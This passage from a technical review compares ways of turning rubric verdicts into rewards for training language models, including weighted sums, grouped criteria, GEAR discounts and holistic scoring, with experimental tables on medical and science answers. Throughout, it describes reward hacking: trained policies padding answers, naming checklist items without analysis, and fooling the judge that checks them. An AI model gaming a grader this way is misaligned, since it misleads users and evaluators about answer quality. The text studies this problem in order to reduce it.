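The judges agree that training made medical answers worse and writing better, but they disagree about whether it improved science answers. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. In another study, a policy learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to check it.

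People played a smaller part in these studies. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, medical and science experts graded about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, the strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This supports the panel's verdicts on single criteria, but the responses came from older GPT-4 models, not from policies that had learned to exploit a judge. For CHERRL, two of the researchers checked the rubric scores from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians wrote the criteria that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* withheld from training, but a model applied them. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues had people compare answers from before and after training, so their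 claims about overall quality rest on models' judgments.

Exams with an answer key avoid the problem of biased judges. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports results on MedQA, a medical exam, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, before and after training on weighted rubric scores in the same field as each exam.

| Model | MedQA before | MedQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
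| Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 62.6% | 41.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 68.9% | 42.9% | 49.8% |

The science scores rose, and the medical scores fell slightly or stayed the same. The medical policies therefore seem to have kept most of their knowledge. If their answers did get much worse, the problem is more likely in what the answers included and where it appeared. A multiple-choice exam can't detect, for example, that an answer first advises calling emergency services 2,000 characters in.

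## Training runs that change only how criteria are combined

To measure how much harm the sum itself does, researchers have to keep the prompts, criteria and judge fixed and change only how the judge's verdicts are combined into a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the most direct experiment of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical prompts whose rubrics mostly had 20 to 30 criteria, and ran each main version three times.

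They scored the results in two ways. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on each conversation's own rubric. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, about two per conversation, which the researchers withheld from training. These criteria cover whether the response gets the main decision right for the user. One criterion, for example, is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

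Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that message.

### The same criteria in groups

One alternative is the all-or-nothing grouping described earlier, with two to five groups per rubric. If *I*ₖ is the set of criteria in group *k*, the reward is

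$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

Here *q* is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested this with the original wording of every criterion, and also tested holistic scoring with the original criteria provided.

Their own method, ProRubric, also has a language model rewrite each group as a short paragraph. The paragraph ends in a failure clause, which states a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes a response fail the group whatever else it contains. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

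| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Holistic score, original wording | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
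| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

In the smaller model, grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training on the sum, and holistic scoring recovered 10.7. The larger model showed the same pattern, with appropriateness at 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum, 40.9 with groups in the original wording, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with holistic scoring. The way criteria are combined therefore explains a substantial part of the loss. Most of the loss remained under every alternative in the smaller model, while holistic scoring recovered just over half of it in the larger one.

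The results don't show that strict all-or-nothing groups are the right formula. Rating each group from 0 to 3 worked about as well as passing or failing it. The judge also gives one verdict on a whole group, whereas the formula multiplies separate verdicts on each criterion. A judge that reads seven criteria together may pass a response that misses a minor one. If separate verdicts were multiplied, a response with an independent 0.8 probability of meeting each of the seven criteria would pass the group only 21% of the time.

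Grouping criteria also doesn't prioritize the most important one. No grouping of the four chest-tightness criteria ranks the response with only the emergency call above the response with the other three. If the call has its own group, the response with only the call still earns 10 points and the other earns 12. If the call shares a group with any other criterion, the response with only the call earns 0. Fixing the ranking would require different weights or adding a failure clause for a missing call to every group.

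### Editing answers to find out what earns points

The researchers also looked for faults in the sum without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Sum | Groups, original wording | Holistic | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
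| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

When the criteria are summed, naming an item raises the score by 7.3 points and deleting the key advice lowers it by 0.9, so an answer that did both would probably gain points overall. Grouping removes the gain from naming an item. ProRubric's failure clauses penalize the needless test, although no criterion in the original rubrics forbids it.

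However, deleting the key advice lowers every reward by at most 2.2 points, which is small given that even a harmless paraphrase changes the reward by about one point. This is probably because the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group, so failing one more requirement in that group changed nothing. Grouping therefore seems to help mainly by removing an incentive to pad, at least at the start of training.

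It doesn't remove every such incentive. Adding correct, relevant material that nobody asked for raised the sum by 22.7 points. In a separate comparison on 35 medical answers, a larger addition raised the sum by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8. This may be why ProRubric's answers still grew to three times the length of the untrained model's.

### Length, weights and a missing criterion

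Length alone doesn't explain the difference in results between the two rewards. Halving the length limit made the sum-trained policy's answers 42% shorter but raised their appropriateness by only 1.1 points. ProRubric's answers were longer than these shortened answers but more appropriate. When the researchers limited both policies to 2,048 tokens, a judge preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the sum-trained policy's in 83% of comparisons with a clear winner.

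The test of new weights is less conclusive. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, which were 13.5% of the total. They set the weights of formatting criteria (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%) to zero, and those of criteria requiring needless tests (2.6%) to −1. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3.

This reweighting was far too mild to test strict priority. If all the criteria start with equal weights, the critical ones together hold 38% of the positive weight after the change, so a response that misses all of them can still earn 62% of the points. In a rubric with 30 criteria, about four are critical and 20 ordinary ones keep their weights. One critical criterion would need more than 20 times the weight of an ordinary one to outweigh those 20. The experiment shows that modest reweighting didn't help, but not whether much steeper weights would.

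Adding a criterion did help. The researchers added the same one to every rubric, rewarding responses that answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. With this criterion, the sum-trained policy reached an appropriateness of 34.2, almost the same as grouping achieved without it. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the criterion closely matches what the physician criteria measure. But the result shows that a sum can recover about as much as grouping does if the rubric's writer knows what is missing and gives it enough weight. In a rubric with four groups, the new criterion made up a fifth of the total weight.

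Combining the two remedies worked better than using either alone, so they seem to correct largely different faults. With the extra criterion, ProRubric reached 43.1 and holistic scoring reached 44.1.

A penalty for drifting from the untrained model also preserves appropriateness, mostly by preventing change. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric's policy scored 48.0 for appropriateness and the sum's policy scored 27.9, but the sum's policy had also drifted much further, and its answers were 12,300 characters long compared with 4,900 for ProRubric's. Comparing policies with similar appropriateness is fairer. With a coefficient of 0.04, the sum's policy scored 49.3 for appropriateness and 28.4 for coverage, while ProRubric's policy with the weaker penalty scored 48.0 and 30.5. ProRubric's advantage is then about two points of coverage.

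One method did beat the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate ready-made responses, each the best of six by rubric score. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. Using rubric scores to choose among existing answers therefore didn't cause the damage that maximising them did, though those answers may have been good for other reasons. Imitation also lowered the larger model's accuracy on the GPQA science exam by 12 points.

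### Disagreement among the judges

DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied all these appropriateness scores. On HealthBench's set of physician-labelled verdicts, its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a measure called balanced F1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria about whether a response has the right level of complexity, with 0.45 compared with the physicians' 0.57. Two other judges scored the same policies:

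| Training reward | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 33.7 | 78.0 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| Holistic score | 36.7 | 21.6 | 77.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 20.3 | 75.9 |

All three judges rank the sum last, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a single judge. But DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna still rate every alternative in the table far below the untrained model, while Doubao-lite rates the model trained with holistic scoring almost as high as the untrained one.

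Doubao-lite comes from the same family as the judge used in training, so it probably shares some of the weaknesses the policies learned to exploit. The share of physician criteria that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek failed rose from 27.5% before training to between 44% and 46% after training on the sum. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek chose ProRubric's medical answers over the untrained model's in 67% of decided cases, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

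### Science, dialogue and writing

To compare fields, the researchers used four general criteria: answering the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, including only helpful material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how training changed the score on 200 prompts per field.

| Field | Untrained score | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric |
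|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

ProRubric did better than the sum in every field, but it changes the wording of the criteria as well as how they are combined. In dialogue, with the original wording, grouping the criteria beat the sum by 7.6 points in the one run tested, and holistic scoring beat it by 5.1 to 5.9 points. With the original wording in science, neither method beat the sum by more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric beat it by an average of 7.5. Most of ProRubric's advantage in science must therefore come from something other than combining the same text differently. Rewriting the science criteria one by one didn't reproduce the gain, so the benefit may depend on doing both the rewriting and the grouping.

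This could be because science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 in the other fields, and many require a derivation. Naming an item without analyzing it left the reward unchanged for 195 of 300 science answers. A policy can still raise its score by adding extra correct material, but the general criteria penalize such additions.

Whether such material makes an answer worse is debatable. DeepSeek preferred the sum-trained policy's science answers to the untrained model's in nearly every comparison with a clear winner. But when it judged whether the answers it had preferred included only helpful material, it passed at most 1% of them, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers.

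Writing improved even under the sum, and the researchers don't know why. ProRubric does worse than the sum on tasks that reward breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests coverage of scholarly topics, Qwen3-4B scored 61.1 after ProRubric training and 62.9 after training on the sum. Across seven benchmarks from all four fields, ProRubric averaged 46.9 and the sum 45.6.

### Discounts for unmet prerequisites

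GEAR, the method of Lv and colleagues, uses the discounts described earlier. A criterion keeps 60% of its credit when a weak prerequisite is unmet and 20% when a strong one is unmet. GEAR also has activation links for criteria that apply only in some contexts, and these criteria get no credit when the link is unmet.

Because the judge may be unsure, GEAR works with probabilities. Let *p*ᵢ be the judge's probability that the response meets criterion *i*, and λ the share of credit that survives an unmet prerequisite. The adjusted probability is

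$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where Pa(*i*) is the set of criteria that *i* depends on. GEAR calculates the prerequisites first, then adds up the weights multiplied by the adjusted probabilities.

In the potassium example, a response should explain that the patient's level is normal and then conclude that low potassium is probably not the cause. Suppose the conclusion is worth 5 points, and the judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to the conclusion but only 0.3 to the explanation. Because the explanation is a strong prerequisite, the conclusion's adjusted probability is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 0.40. The conclusion therefore earns 2.0 points. It would earn 4.5 under a sum and none under a hard gate, which removes all credit when the judge marks a prerequisite as unmet.

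Lv and colleagues trained two models with each reward, using the same verdicts and graphs, and averaged three runs.

| Model and reward | HealthBench-500 | WritingBench | PLawBench (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard gates | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sum | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard gates | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 |
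| Llama-3.1-8B, GEAR | 62.5 | 82.4 | 76.9 |

The gains depend on having the right links. When Lv and colleagues connected criteria at random, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.8 on HealthBench, slightly below its score with the sum. With the correct links but the same discount for all of them, it scored 60.4.

These scores come from the benchmarks' own rubrics, so they measure coverage rather than anything like the withheld physician criteria. Lv and colleagues also used HealthBench's official procedure, which adds up separate verdicts, and GEAR still led 61.5 to 55.2. Training on discounted credit therefore produced a higher sum than training on the sum itself. This suggests that GEAR gives the policy a better learning signal, perhaps by putting prerequisites first, but it doesn't show that the sum misrepresents what physicians value.

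Human annotators compared 250 pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced each one, and preferred GEAR's response in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. They judged how well the responses seemed to fit the rubric, not whether an expert would consider them correct.

### Why hard gates failed and groups helped

Hard gates and all-or-nothing groups both withhold credit when a related criterion fails. But hard gates scored 2.1 points below the sum on HealthBench-500, while all-or-nothing groups in the original wording raised coverage by 1.7 points over the sum.

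Hard gates removed much of the credit that responses deserved. Lv and colleagues had people label 300 cases. Where people judged that a response met both a criterion and its prerequisite, GEAR kept 65% of the dependent criterion's credit and hard gates kept 23%. In an automatic version of the test, which used cases where the judge had passed both criteria, hard gates kept only 19%. Failures on other prerequisites probably removed the rest, because a criterion scores nothing if any of its prerequisites fails, and one mistaken verdict can cancel credit for several criteria.

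The size of the discount seems to matter less than whether the reward treats uncertain verdicts as definite. In one version of GEAR, an unmet weak prerequisite left 13% of the credit and an unmet strong one left 0.2%. This is almost as severe as a hard gate, but Qwen2.5-7B trained with it averaged 68.0 across the three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 with the sum and 64.0 with hard gates. This version still distinguished a prerequisite with a 0.4 probability of being met from one with a 0.1 probability, whereas a hard gate treats both as failures.

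Grouping criteria avoids this chain of errors because the judge gives one verdict on the whole group. If the judge applies the criteria leniently, a response can have a small omission without losing all its points.

The two studies also used different judges, models, training settings and outcome measures. Most of the benefit of grouping was in appropriateness, which Lv and colleagues didn't measure, so hard gates might have improved appropriateness while lowering coverage. A direct test would train models with hard gates, GEAR and groups on the same medical prompts and score all three on the withheld physician criteria.

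### One rating for the whole response

Gunjal and colleagues compared a sum of criterion scores with holistic scoring in 2025, before these more elaborate methods appeared. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Holistic scoring gave the best results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues concluded that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". Holistic scoring with the rubric improved performance by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA, in relative terms, over ratings from a judge that saw no rubric. These figures measure the benefit of showing the judge a rubric, not the advantage of holistic scoring over a weighted sum.

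The importance labels shown to the judge, such as Essential and Optional, may have added little. In a separate test by Gunjal and colleagues, training with complete rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 37.2%. Removing the labels gave 38.8%, and keeping only the Essential criteria gave 34.9%, so the nonessential criteria were useful.

The 2026 medical experiment gives stronger evidence for preferring holistic scoring because it used the withheld criteria and three runs. In that experiment, holistic scoring matched ProRubric without new groups or rewritten text. Its scores also varied least across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, compared with 2.2 for the sum and 2.7 for ProRubric.

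The holistic policy's apparent advantage in coverage is less certain. DeepSeek gave it 34.9 and the sum-trained policy 32.1, but Doubao-lite gave them 56.0 and 55.8. A policy trained on the sum may score as well as the holistic policy with the judge used in training, and score lower only when a different judge checks the same criteria.

### One group of criteria at a time

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) trains on different kinds of criteria in turn instead of adding them up. It sorts HealthBench's criteria into completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Each stage of training rewards only one of these, so during the accuracy stage a policy can't make up for inaccuracy by being more complete. Within each group, the reward is still a weighted sum.

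| Model | Sum of all criteria | One group at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Each training step also took roughly half as long. But the final rubric scores come from Qwen3-32B, the same judge that supplied the training rewards. In runs with Qwen3-4B as the training judge, the sum-trained policy scored 0.85 under that judge but only 0.63 under Qwen3-32B.

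Lan attributes the gains to the spread of rewards. If the scores on *M* groups of criteria each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, a sum that gives group *m* a share β of the weight has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_{m=1}^{M}\beta_m^2\Big)$$

The variance of the weighted sum is smaller than σ² unless the groups are perfectly correlated or one has all the weight. In Lan's measurements, the sum had a variance of 0.10, and the separate groups had variances of 0.16 to 0.20. But the explanation is incomplete, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels differences in spread.

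Training on the groups in turn still requires deciding on priorities. Lan also tried choosing the next group by testing all five on part of the data. Over 15 stages, this procedure selected each group three times, and only the order differed. The best order scored 0.746 with Qwen3-4B, compared with an average of 0.712 for random orders, a larger difference than the one between alternating and the sum. A physician who cared much more about accuracy than completeness would have to decide how many stages to give each, which is much like choosing a weight.

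### Vetoes and criteria that are already met

A veto is the simplest exception to summing criterion scores, but few experiments isolate its effect. *CARE* uses one for its rules against reward hacking and cites *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) as earlier evidence that veto rewards work.

*V-Rubrics* applies the veto described earlier to questions about images. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with three rewards and tested it on general and academic questions with known answers.

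| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 66.25% |
| Answer and summed rubric score | 67.74% |
| Answer and separate credit for each criterion | 68.04% |

In the third version, the training procedure normalizes each criterion separately. Then, if it can find the sentence that supports the judge's verdict, it gives credit only to the words up to that sentence. These changes added 0.30 points to the 1.49 gained from including a rubric. The researchers didn't train a version without the veto, so the veto's contribution is unknown. Their rubric judge doesn't receive the image, so any error in a criterion's description of the image goes directly into the reward.

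*Focal Reward* (2026) addresses saturation, where the policy's best responses already score well on a criterion and have little room to improve. The method accounts for this remaining room when it combines the scores. It requires the actual scores, because differences between responses don't reveal saturation. Responses that score 0.2 and 0.4 on a criterion differ by as much as responses that score 0.8 and 1.0, but only the second pair is near the maximum.

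Such a rule can direct training towards weak areas, but it bases a criterion's importance on how much the policy can still improve on it. A policy that nearly always urges the chest-tightness user to make the emergency call has more room to improve on lifestyle advice, but that doesn't make lifestyle advice more important.

### What the alternatives cost

Combining criteria into fewer verdicts gives GRPO fewer differences in reward to learn from. With four pass-or-fail groups, a rubric can produce at most 16 different rewards, however many criteria it contains. When ProRubric merged all the criteria into one group, 63% to 66% of the sampled sets of responses received identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them. Appropriateness was still 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

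Verdicts on broad criteria can also be unreliable. The criterion that asked responses to stay in scope and suit the user improved appropriateness, even though the training judge often applied it inaccurately. DeepSeek reviewed a sample of the judge's failing verdicts on the untrained model's answers and found 52% unjustified. The judge failed 54% of the original answers, 57% after the researchers deleted the key sentence, and 82% after they added checklist terms. It was mostly detecting extra material, which the sum-trained policy happened to produce too much of.

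Finally, a sum is easier to inspect. If a response scores 12/22, the separate verdicts show which criteria earned the points. A failed group doesn't show which requirement the response missed, and a holistic rating of 6 doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria. GEAR keeps the separate verdicts and traces each discount to a particular link, but someone has to check the links and look for missing ones. To see which criteria the policy neglects under groups or holistic ratings, a developer could have the judge check each criterion separately on a sample of responses and leave those verdicts out of the reward, so that the policy isn't rewarded for meeting criteria one by one.
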